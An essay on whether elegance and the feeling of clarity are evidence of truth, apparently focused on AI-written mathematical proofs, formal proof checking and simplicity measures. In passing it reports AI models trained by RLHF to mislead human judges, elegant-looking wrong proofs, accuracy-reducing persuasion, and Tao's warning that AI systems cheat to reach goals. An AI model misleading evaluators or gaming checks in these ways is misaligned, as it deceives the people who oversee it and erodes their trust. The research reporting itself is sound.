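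The puzzles, unlike claims that nobody can check, have answers that are easy to verify. Once "apple" comes to mind, it takes a second to see that "pineapple", "crab apple" and "apple sauce" are all familiar terms, so part of the feeling that the answer is right may come from a successful check. A person who has a sudden insight about how consciousness arises from matter has no comparable way to confirm it.

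Wrong answers can also produce this feeling. In *Eliciting False Insights with Semantic Priming* (2022), Hilary Grimmer and colleagues had participants study lists of related words and then solve anagrams. Some anagrams looked like a word related to the list but spelled a different one. Participants often gave the related word, which was wrong, and reported an "aha" experience.

In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave 300 participants statements with one word scrambled, so they had to solve an anagram before judging whether each statement was true. Solving the anagram made people rate the statement as more likely to be true, even if it was false. The effect was largest, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha" experience. The feeling of being right carried over from the anagram to the statement, although solving the anagram was no evidence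 that the statement was true.

### Clarity and the end of inquiry

A misleading feeling does more damage if it also stops people from looking for mistakes. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some way to decide when they have thought enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests that they often go by how clear things feel, continuing to think while they are confused and stopping when the matter seems clear.

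Treating a feeling of clarity as a reason to stop asking questions is usually a sensible way to save effort, but other people can exploit it. Food manufacturers can make snacks that satisfy a taste for sugar and fat without providing much nourishment. In Nguyen's view, someone who wants to prevent questions can similarly design ideas that feel clear without providing much understanding. Real understanding lets people explain new cases and see connections, so the designer makes both easy. A conspiracy theory, for example, provides a quick explanation for almost anything, including the evidence against it. Nguyen's other main example is how institutions use numbers. A ranking of schools makes them easy to compare because it leaves out whatever is hard to measure.

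Some experimental evidence fits Schwarz's account. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer. Schwarz interprets this to mean that participants consulted their knowledge only when a statement felt so hard to process that something seemed wrong. If so, people may fail to use evidence they already have.

Nguyen recommends that people treat an unusually satisfying feeling of clarity as a reason to investigate further, much as they learn to be wary of food that tastes too good. But good explanations feel clear too, and nobody can investigate them all. The advice makes most sense when the claim matters a great deal or when someone stands to gain if people accept it.

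The philosopher J. D. Trout distrusts the sense of understanding even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he attributes much of this feeling to two common biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it, so an explanation of the result seems better than it is. They also tend to be surer of their judgments than their accuracy warrants. Trout concludes that a good explanation has to be accurate, and that feeling that one understands is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

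The feeling of understanding seems to carry some information. In Kinnear and Inglis's study, students' ratings of how well they understood Cantor's proof had a correlation of 0.48 with their test scores. But the proof was correct, so this shows only that students could partly tell how well they had followed it. Someone can follow a false theory just as well. An astronomer who had mastered Ptolemy's system understood how every circle contributed to a planet's motion, though the planets don't move that way.

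Stephen Grimm argues in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) that the feeling may be reliable if a person's background beliefs are mostly accurate. This fits the finding that statements feel easier to people who believe them. A doctor with accurate beliefs about the body may be right to distrust a diagnosis that doesn't make sense to her, but the same feeling would have misled a doctor who believed that illness comes from an imbalance of four fluids.

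### Intuitions trained by feedback

People can learn to treat a feeling of ease as a sign of truth or of falsehood. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, Unkelbach first showed participants statements whose truth they already knew. For one group, the true statements were easy to read and the false ones hard. For another group it was the other way round. He then showed them statements whose truth they didn't know, such as a claim about how cactuses reproduce. The first group more often accepted the statements that were easy to read, and the second group those that were hard to read. The reversal also appeared when repetition, rather than clear print, made statements feel easy.

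People also interpret repetition differently depending on the question they are answering. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repeated information can seem more fake as well as more true. This would be surprising if ease of processing simply made people feel more positive about a statement.

Training can make intuition accurate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached this conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition and Klein had studied experts who relied on it successfully. They agreed that accurate intuition requires regular connections between what the expert can notice and what happens next, and enough practice and feedback for the expert to learn them. Experienced intensive care nurses, for instance, can sometimes recognise an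 infection in a premature baby before a blood test confirms it. People who pick individual stocks get plenty of feedback, but prices are so unpredictable that there is little for them to learn.

Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is accurate. A stock picker can feel as sure as a nurse whose intuitions are more reliable. So we have to look at how someone acquired an intuition, not just how strongly they feel it.

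By this standard, mathematicians have good conditions for learning which approaches to a problem will work. They try many ideas and often discover within days that one has failed, so a feeling that an argument is right may draw on thousands of earlier attempts. They get much less feedback on whether famous conjectures are true, because few are settled in a lifetime. In physics, aesthetic induction depends on feedback from experiments, and a theorist working on quantum gravity gets almost none. Even if that theorist's sense of what is right comes from excellent training, the training was on other problems.

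## Elegant errors and ugly successes in the work of AI systems

Experienced mathematicians usually form an opinion of a new proof before checking any of its steps. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, compare this first impression to a smell. Kahneman and Klein would call it a trained intuition, but mathematicians trained it on proofs written by other people, and AI systems now write proofs too.

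### Why bad proofs used to smell bad

Published proofs contain many mistakes. Authors correct some of them in print, specialists warn each other about others, and the rest stay in the literature. Referees seldom have time to check every line, since papers in some fields run to more than a hundred pages. The longer papers get, the more referees rely on whether the argument seems right. According to Klowden and Tao, mathematicians often check plausible arguments lightly and save their scepticism for surprising ones.

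Some signs of a bad proof concern its presentation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong, including ignoring the usual typesetting software and spending pages on textbook material. Other signs concern the argument itself. For example, if a method would also prove something known to be false, it must contain a mistake.

A proof smells good when it gives the reader some insight into how the assumptions lead to the conclusion, which steps matter most and which are routine. Klowden and Tao think this also makes a proof more robust. One wrong minus sign can ruin a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear, someone can probably repair the calculation without abandoning the main idea. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that a reviewer found a serious flaw in the proof of Fermat's last theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in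 1993, and that Wiles took another year to fix it.

Judging an argument by its smell worked because people who reason badly usually also write badly. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. A language model can write a confident, well-organised page whether or not the argument is sound. A reader can still check whether a method proves too much, but that takes more work than spotting bad writing did.

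Klowden and Tao also expect correct proofs that are "odorless". An AI system trained only to satisfy a proof checker could write proofs that look much like good human ones and contain no errors, but give the reader strangely little insight. A mathematician's sense of whether a proof smells right would then not help in finding either mistakes or ideas.

### What polish does to the evidence

In the example of the 1,000 claims, 60% of the 200 true claims and 20% of the 800 false ones are elegant, so an elegant claim is true with probability 120/280, or about 43%. Suppose an AI system rewrites all the claims, so that 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones look elegant. An elegant claim is then true with probability 190/910, or about 21%, which is barely above the 20% of all claims that are true. The table also shows what happens if the system rewrites only half of the true claims and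 half of the false ones.

| Claims rewritten | Elegant and true | Elegant and false | Likelihood ratio of elegance | Probability that an elegant claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 160 | 3 | 43% |
| Half | 155 | 440 | 1.4 | 26% |
| All | 190 | 720 | 1.06 | 21% |

If the system rewrites half of the claims, people who wrote elegantly without its help lose credibility too. They wrote 140 of the elegant claims in the middle row, and 60 of those are true, which is still 43%. But a reader who can't tell these claims from the rewritten ones has to give every elegant claim the same 26% chance of being true. Authors who say where they used AI therefore give readers useful evidence.

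Clumsiness is still a warning, because with these figures, in all three cases, a claim that looks clumsy has an 11% probability of being true. But readers see the warning much less often when the system rewrites everything, since the number of clumsy claims falls from 720 to 90. Mathematicians also use smell to decide what is worth checking. Someone who checks only the elegant claims has 280 to check if the system rewrites nothing and 910 if it rewrites everything.

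A better AI system would raise the prior. If 900 of the 1,000 claims were true and the system had polished all of them, an elegant claim would have about a 90% chance of being true. As with familiar statements, though, almost all of that probability would come from the prior.

Language models write polished text because developers train them on human writing. Klowden and Tao point out that a model's proof can look flawless, because it is generated to resemble a correct human proof, and still contain an elementary mistake, such as treating all odd numbers as prime. Models have improved a great deal since Klowden and Tao wrote this in March 2026, but the mistakes that remain are written just as fluently.

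### Wrong answers that convince

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what makes one AI-written proof better than another. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 competition problems with known answers. To measure conciseness, they had a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, and recorded how much it removed. Another model compared pairs of proofs and judged which needed less calculation and which was easier to follow.

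The researchers noticed that when models fail to solve a problem, they often produce a wrong proof that looks elegant. Such proofs would have inflated the ratings of weak models, so the main results compare two proofs only if both are correct. With this restriction, four of the five measures correlated weakly with a model's accuracy, between 0.2 and 0.4. The fifth measure, how well a model can solve a problem by a method the user asks for, had a correlation of 0.89. A high correlation is expected for this measure because an attempt counts only if the proof is correct.

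These weak correlations show that the models that are right most often don't reliably write the neatest correct proofs. Qwen3.5-397B tended to look for elegant ideas where other models used brute force, but it was right on only 29% of the problems, the lowest figure among the 13 main models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 61%, with proofs that were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. The correlations cover only correct proofs, so they don't show whether a simple proof is more likely to be correct than a complicated one.

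Petrov and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the wrong proofs included. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and three of the measures, calculated from their published ratings for the 13 models.

| Measure | Correct proofs only | All proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| Avoiding heavy calculation | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Being easy to follow | 0.22 | −0.77 |

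When wrong proofs are included, the models whose proofs are easiest to follow tend to be wrong most often. Step-3.5-Flash solved 34% of the problems but got the highest rating for avoiding heavy calculation. Its wrong solutions were often high-level arguments with little detail, and a proof of a hard theorem is easy to keep simple if it leaves out the hard part. We can't turn these correlations into a likelihood ratio, because they compare whole models instead of single proofs, and because an AI judge decided what was easy to follow. But they suggest that in a mix of correct and incorrect AI-written proofs, simplicity may well be a sign that a proof is wrong.

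Asking a model for elegance can also make it less accurate, and some kinds of elegance reduce accuracy more than others. When the researchers told 11 of the models to be as brief as possible, the median drop in accuracy was 10.9 percentage points, because the models skipped steps that the proof needed. A milder request for brevity lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and a request for lighter calculation lowered it by only 2.3.

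In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to express how uncertain the model was.

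Some training methods make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues studied a common method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people with a few minutes to judge each answer accepted more of the models' answers as correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programming problems. In terms of the 1,000 claims, the training made elegance more common among the false ones.

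Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Specific details sound like the result of research, but a language model can produce them without doing any, and each additional detail could be wrong.

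### Strange designs that worked

AI systems also produce ugly work that turns out to be right. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved several problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Klowden and Tao note that its proofs contained redundant steps and steps that nobody could explain, but a proof checker confirmed that the proofs were correct.

Physicists have had similar experiences with experiments designed by AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology looked for ways to improve LIGO, the pair of detectors that first observed gravitational waves. In each detector, laser beams travel along two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Adhikari's team used software that the physicist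 Mario Krenn had first written for tabletop experiments. They let it combine lenses, mirrors and lasers freely, in detectors that could be hundreds of kilometres long.

The software's first designs were too complicated for anyone to understand. Adhikari said that they had no sense of symmetry or beauty and that "it was just a mess." His team cleaned them up, but even then he would have called the result ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. It took months to work out what the design did. The software had added a ring three kilometres long, in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. This probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about it.

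Another of Krenn's projects shows that complexity can't be the only reason people distrust such designs. It concerned entangled particles, which share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles that have never interacted. The method starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A suitable measurement on B and C destroys them both but leaves A and D entangled.

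Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a program called PyTheus to look for the best way to do this. The program represents an experiment as a network of points and lines, calculates how far its output is from the desired quantum state, and adjusts the network until the difference disappears. It produced an arrangement that looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. But the new arrangement was simpler than Zeilinger's, and it used an idea from a different area of optics, the interference of several photons. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

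Krenn's doubt therefore came from unfamiliarity, not complexity, as McAllister's theory of aesthetic induction would predict. Physicists had learned what such an experiment should look like from one very successful design, so a better one with none of its features looked like a mistake. This expectation did not affect the program, because it scored designs only by how close they came to the goal.

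We can't get a likelihood ratio for ugliness from either case because, as with beauty, nobody has counted the failures. But the physicists didn't need one, because they already had a reliable theory of how light behaves. They could calculate what each design would do, and they could also build the one for entangled particles.

Calculation is less decisive when an AI system proposes a new law. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, and it fitted the data better than a formula that people had devised. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that the new formula lacks "the story about how you get there". Without that story, physicists have less reason to expect the formula to hold for clumps unlike those in the data. They can test it by collecting more data, but until then their only evidence for it is how well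 it fits the data they have.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language of a widely used proof checker. There was no written proof for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages as unreadable. (He later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).)

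The announced proof of the Riemann Hypothesis looked unreliable by the old standards. Its author worked for a company that had gone public that week. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Nobody could identify the key steps. Yet before anyone had finished checking the proof, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99%, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it.

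On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a different proof, about 900 pages long. He had been working on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and saw no major gaps. His opinion is based on expert reading, which is still how mathematicians judge most proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that others are still working through the draft. Mathematicians are not yet sure of Masullo's proof, although they were sure of the other one within a day without anyone having read it.

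### What a proof checker certifies

A Lean proof has to spell out every step in a precise language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks the proof. The kernel accepts a step only if the step follows, by one of a few fixed rules, from the axioms or from what the proof has already established. If a proof has established that n is even and that the square of any even number is divisible by 4, the kernel will accept that n² is divisible by 4. It will reject the statement that n² is divisible by 8, however well the author explains it, because that doesn't follow (if n is 2, n² is 4).

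Claude may have guessed some of the steps or reached them by reasoning that no person would recognise, but a step that follows is valid whoever proposed it and however it was found. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, called the computer "way pickier than I am".

Once a reliable checker has accepted a proof, the proof's elegance adds little evidence that it is correct. Suppose the 1,000 claims are proofs, 200 of them valid, and a checker accepts every valid proof and, because of some bug, 1 in 10,000 invalid ones. Its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, compared with 3 for elegance before AI systems began to polish everything. The prior odds of 1 to 4 become 2,500 to 1, so a proof that passes has a 99.96% probability of being valid. If the bug affects elegant and ugly proofs equally often, that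 probability rises to 99.99% for an elegant proof and falls to 99.92% for an ugly one.

The obvious weak point is a bug in Lean, which has had bugs before. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. As with witnesses, this helps to the extent that the checkers fail independently. Two programs by different people are unlikely to contain the same mistake, but both could follow a wrong description of Lean's logic. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities also checked an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This is a sensible precaution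 with AI-written code, since Tao has warned that AI systems "will cheat like crazy" to reach a goal.

The theorem that the checker verifies may not be the one people had in mind. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Fermat's natural numbers start at 1. If someone writes the theorem in a formal language where they start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI system could produce a valid disproof of the theorem as written.

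The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean. It says that if Riemann's zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement mentions 1 because Mathlib assigns the function a value there. The zeta function is actually undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A reader has to know such conventions to be sure the formal statement means what Riemann meant.

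Experts had examined this statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The communities put it in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what the 17 million lines proved. People therefore had to judge only the short statement and the definitions it depends on. Klowden and Tao point out that even these could be wrong if someone subtly altered a key definition in a shared library. A wrong definition can look just like the right one, so smell offers little protection against this.

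Proof checkers have also become much more practical. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote that writing a proof in formal language usually takes five to ten times as long as writing it the ordinary way, which had limited the method to a few important theorems. AI systems can now do this work at a scale no team of people could match. But a checker is useful only for claims that someone can state precisely and derive from axioms. It could verify a physicist's calculations about supersymmetry, but not that supersymmetric particles exist.

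### Correct proofs that explain nothing

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has promoted proof checkers for years because he worried that human proofs were unreliable. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his description of the situation after the Riemann announcement: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Kontorovich made the same point about his own understanding. Reading an ordinary proof line by line should show someone why the result holds, and he could not yet say he knew why this one did. Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand.

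In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Gamburd uses a remark by Henri Poincaré to explain what a proof checker leaves out. Poincaré wrote that to understand a theory, one has to know why its route was chosen, as well as that no obstacle blocks it. A proof checker shows only that the route is clear. Gamburd thinks AI systems will soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to follow in a lifetime, because developers reward the systems for satisfying the checker, which does not test whether a person could read the proof.

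The philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) that a proof can be formally correct without doing what mathematicians want proofs to do. They discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their concepts and methods while looking for proofs, and with an oracle they would stop looking.

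In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede point out that anyone with enough training can in principle check an ordinary proof without taking another person's word for it. They hold that proofs should be intelligible and easy to share. On this view, someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because a program accepted 17 million lines has a good reason, but it is more like a patient's reason for believing a laboratory test. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being telescope and astronomer in one, and that AI is separating the two roles.

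Buzzard doesn't think this separation is entirely new. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part, and that this is "just how it works". People were also upset when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem, and it is now in the textbooks. The comparison is fair for trust but less so for understanding, because in 1976 people had devised the strategy and could explain it, and the computer only worked through the cases. When Alpöge announced his proof, nobody could fully explain the strategy.

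On November 25, a team at Anthropic released a version of the proof with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Both versions passed the checker, so the short one is no more certain, but it is much easier to study. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written an outline of the short proof and a longer guide to the original. Roughly, the proof bounds one quantity from above and below. The largest term appears in both bounds and cancels, and what is left restricts how far the primes can stray from their expected distribution. Mathematicians who know this can ask whether the same method would work for other problems, which they could not have done from the checker's verdict alone.

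Elegance still has a purpose here. In a summer 2026 lecture quoted by McBurnett, Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for digesting proofs. He thinks the most valuable stage is when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Gamburd describes a similar test that Timothy Gowers has proposed for AI mathematics. Gowers asks whether an AI system can find methods that are surprising at first but later come to seem "beautiful and natural". Both value beauty because people can remember, teach and reuse a natural argument, not because it is a reason to believe the theorem.

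OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, suggests that studying an AI system's proof can reveal things that a checker's verdict does not. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that researchers who took the proof apart found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine.

Elegance is not a sure sign of understanding either, as the students who admired Cantor's proof without following it showed. Incorrect proofs can still teach mathematicians a great deal, and Weatherall and Wolfson argue that some have had exceptional value. A good example is the neat proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. It convinced mathematicians for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. The proof could not be repaired, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken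 built on its main ideas in their 1976 proof.

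## Whether different minds would share our sense of simplicity

Mathematicians who call an AI system's proof elegant or ugly are judging it by a taste they formed on human work. The system may have a different taste, or none. This suggests an argument against relying on simplicity when we judge the work of minds unlike ours. How simple a claim is depends on the concepts used to state it, and different minds may use different concepts. A claim that is simple for one mind may therefore be complex for another, and our finding it simple may be no evidence of whether it is true.

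### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which shows how simplicity depends on concepts. As Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, an object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but someone who believes the second will expect the next emerald to be blue.

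Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" for having a complicated definition that mentions observation, because that depends on which words we start with. He paired "grue" (green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed) with "bleen" (blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed). People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, and bleen if not", so to them "green" would be the complicated word that mentions observation.

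Measurements work the same way. The readings of 1, 2 and 3 on days 1, 2 and 3 fitted both y = x, which predicts 4 for day 4, and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which predicts 10. Another mind might record z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) instead of y. On the first three days, z and y are equal. In terms of z, the theory that predicts 10 becomes z = x, and the theory we found simple becomes z = x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

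W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection favours creatures whose concepts lead to correct predictions. This may explain why nobody uses a version of "grue" that would have led to wrong predictions last century. But natural selection can only remove concepts that have already caused mistakes, and Goodman's "grue" has caused none so far. His example shows that simplicity is relative to concepts, but not that any real mind would have such strange ones.

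### The length of the shortest program

Computer scientists have a definition of simplicity that doesn't mention human taste. The Kolmogorov complexity of a description is the length of the shortest program that produces it, usually measured in bits (binary digits). A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

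The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. If K_A(x) is the complexity of a description x in language A, and K_B(x) is its complexity in language B, then for every x

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where the constant c depends on the two languages but not on x. To see why, suppose that a programmer writes an interpreter for B in language A, which is a program that can run any program written in B. Anyone who puts this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x has an A program for x. The complexity of x in A is therefore at most its complexity in B plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B sets the limit in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

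Suppose that x is simpler than y by g bits in language A. Switching to language B could raise the complexity of x by as much as c bits and lower that of y by as much as c bits. The gap could then shrink to g − 2c, so x is certain to remain simpler only if g is greater than 2c. The table shows the effect when c is 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters, which would be short for an interpreter.

| Comparison | Gap in language A | Smallest possible gap in language B | Is the ranking safe? |
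|---|---|---|---|
| y = x and the formula that predicts 10 | 128 bits | −19,872 bits | No |
| Two theories, one longer by a page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | 4,000 bits | Yes |
| A million zeros and a million coin tosses | nearly 1,000,000 bits | nearly 980,000 bits | Yes |

Any two minds with a c of this size would agree that a million zeros are simpler than a million coin tosses. But scientists usually compare rival theories whose basic laws fit on a few lines, and rarely need to compare a theory with noise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that both minds would rank such short theories the same way. The ranking will usually be the same in languages that people designed, because these share addition, multiplication and loops. For an alien's language, nobody knows how large c would be.

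Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that how much two languages disagree about complexity depends on whether we choose the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages and consider longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks towards zero. But if we start with one sequence, we can find languages that disagree about its complexity by as much as we like. For example, we could design a language in which the program "0" prints an entire encyclopedia and every other program is an ordinary program with a "1" added to the front. Those other programs would be only one bit longer than before, but the encyclopedia would have a complexity of one bit.

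More data help only if one theory fits them better. A program that prints the data must include a correction for everything its theory gets wrong, so a theory that predicts better saves bits with each new observation, and its advantage eventually exceeds 2c. By then the data favour it anyway. When two theories fit equally well, as with green and grue, the difference in program length never grows, and these are the cases where people most want to use simplicity to choose.

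### What Solomonoff's prior justifies

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used the lengths of programs to assign prior probabilities. His prior for a sequence x is roughly the chance that a computer would print x if someone wrote its program by tossing a coin:

prior of x = sum of 2^(−length of p), over the shortest-form programs p whose output begins with x

"Shortest-form" means that no program in the sum has unnecessary digits at the end. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so sequences with short programs get high priors. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, this prior solves the old problem of choosing prior probabilities.

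If a computer could simulate the process that produces a sequence, even a process involving chance, predictions based on the prior will almost certainly converge to the correct probabilities. Someone using the prior would eventually learn to predict a row of zeros, the digits of π or the tosses of a biased coin. This seems to prove that preferring simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the success of Solomonoff's method of prediction does not justify a preference for simplicity. He shows that we can also write Solomonoff's priors as weighted averages of all the processes that a computer can at least approximate. The predictions converge on the right ones because every process has some weight, however small, and not because the simpler ones have more. Suppose a sequence must be either "always 0" or "ten 0s, then 1s for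 ever". Whether we start by giving the simpler possibility 99% or 1%, we will know which is true once we see the eleventh digit. The proof therefore shows that if a computer could simulate the world, a method that gives some weight to every such world will succeed in predicting it.

The weights do affect how quickly a predictor learns. A predictor loses one bit when it gives a 50% chance to what then happens. If it gives the true process a starting weight of 1/1,024, it loses at most 10 bits more over the whole sequence than someone who knew the process from the start. With a starting weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. A preference for short programs therefore helps if the true process has a short program in the language we chose, but this result doesn't establish whether it does.

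How simple a sequence is also depends on the language used to describe it. Neth contrasts a "natural" computer with a "gruesome" one, for which a row of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a row of only zeros. After the same ten zeros, the natural computer could predict another 0 and the gruesome one a 1. Any two of Solomonoff's priors will almost certainly agree eventually, but that gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

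Real minds would not even be guaranteed to agree eventually, because no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. They can use only methods that a computer can carry out, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every such method fails to predict some sequence that a computer can produce. The computer runs the method and always picks as the next digit the one to which the method gives the lower probability, so the method never gives the correct digit more than a 50% chance. Neth points out that different methods can fail on different sequences, so two minds that approximate Solomonoff's prior in different ways may disagree forever, even if they see the same evidence.

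### Would other minds have other concepts?

In *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that alien science could be very different from ours because science depends on the inquirers' senses, needs and interests as well as on nature. Jellyfish-like creatures in a murky sea, with few solid objects around them, might have little use for measurement, and their geometry might deal mostly with what is connected to what. They might know a great deal about currents and never think to ask about electricity or the stars. The same laws of nature would apply to them, but they could ask different questions and describe the answers in different terms.

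*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists largely of temperature differences, and a bat's consists of echoes.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected much more agreement between different minds. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that every intelligence has limited time, memory and materials, so it has to look for ideas that use few resources and solve many problems. He thought there were very few such ideas and that any intelligence would find them. As evidence, he described a search through thousands of the smallest Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer. Most of them stopped at once or repeated themselves forever. A few did something more interesting, and some of those counted. He concluded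 that anyone who explores simple processes will soon come across arithmetic, and will find nothing similar that is nearly as simple.

Minsky ranked his machines by their size in one particular notation. Goodman could object that counting might appear late in the ranking under another notation, and in principle he would be right. But we would have to devise that notation specifically to make counting appear late, whereas nobody had designed Minsky's machines to count.

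The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Minsky gives some reason to expect agreement about very basic ideas, such as number and cause. Rescher's examples mostly concern developed sciences, whose concepts depend on a long history of particular problems. A physicist with a very different kind of mind might share our arithmetic and still find Dirac's equation roundabout. Disputes about elegance in physics usually concern developed theories like Dirac's, so Rescher's doubts matter more there.

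### Do AI models form the same concepts?

We have no alien minds to study, but researchers can compare AI models that learned from different material. A model turns each picture or sentence into a representation, a long list of numbers, and gives similar lists to things it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of different models are becoming more alike as the models improve, because all of them are approaching the same statistical picture of reality.

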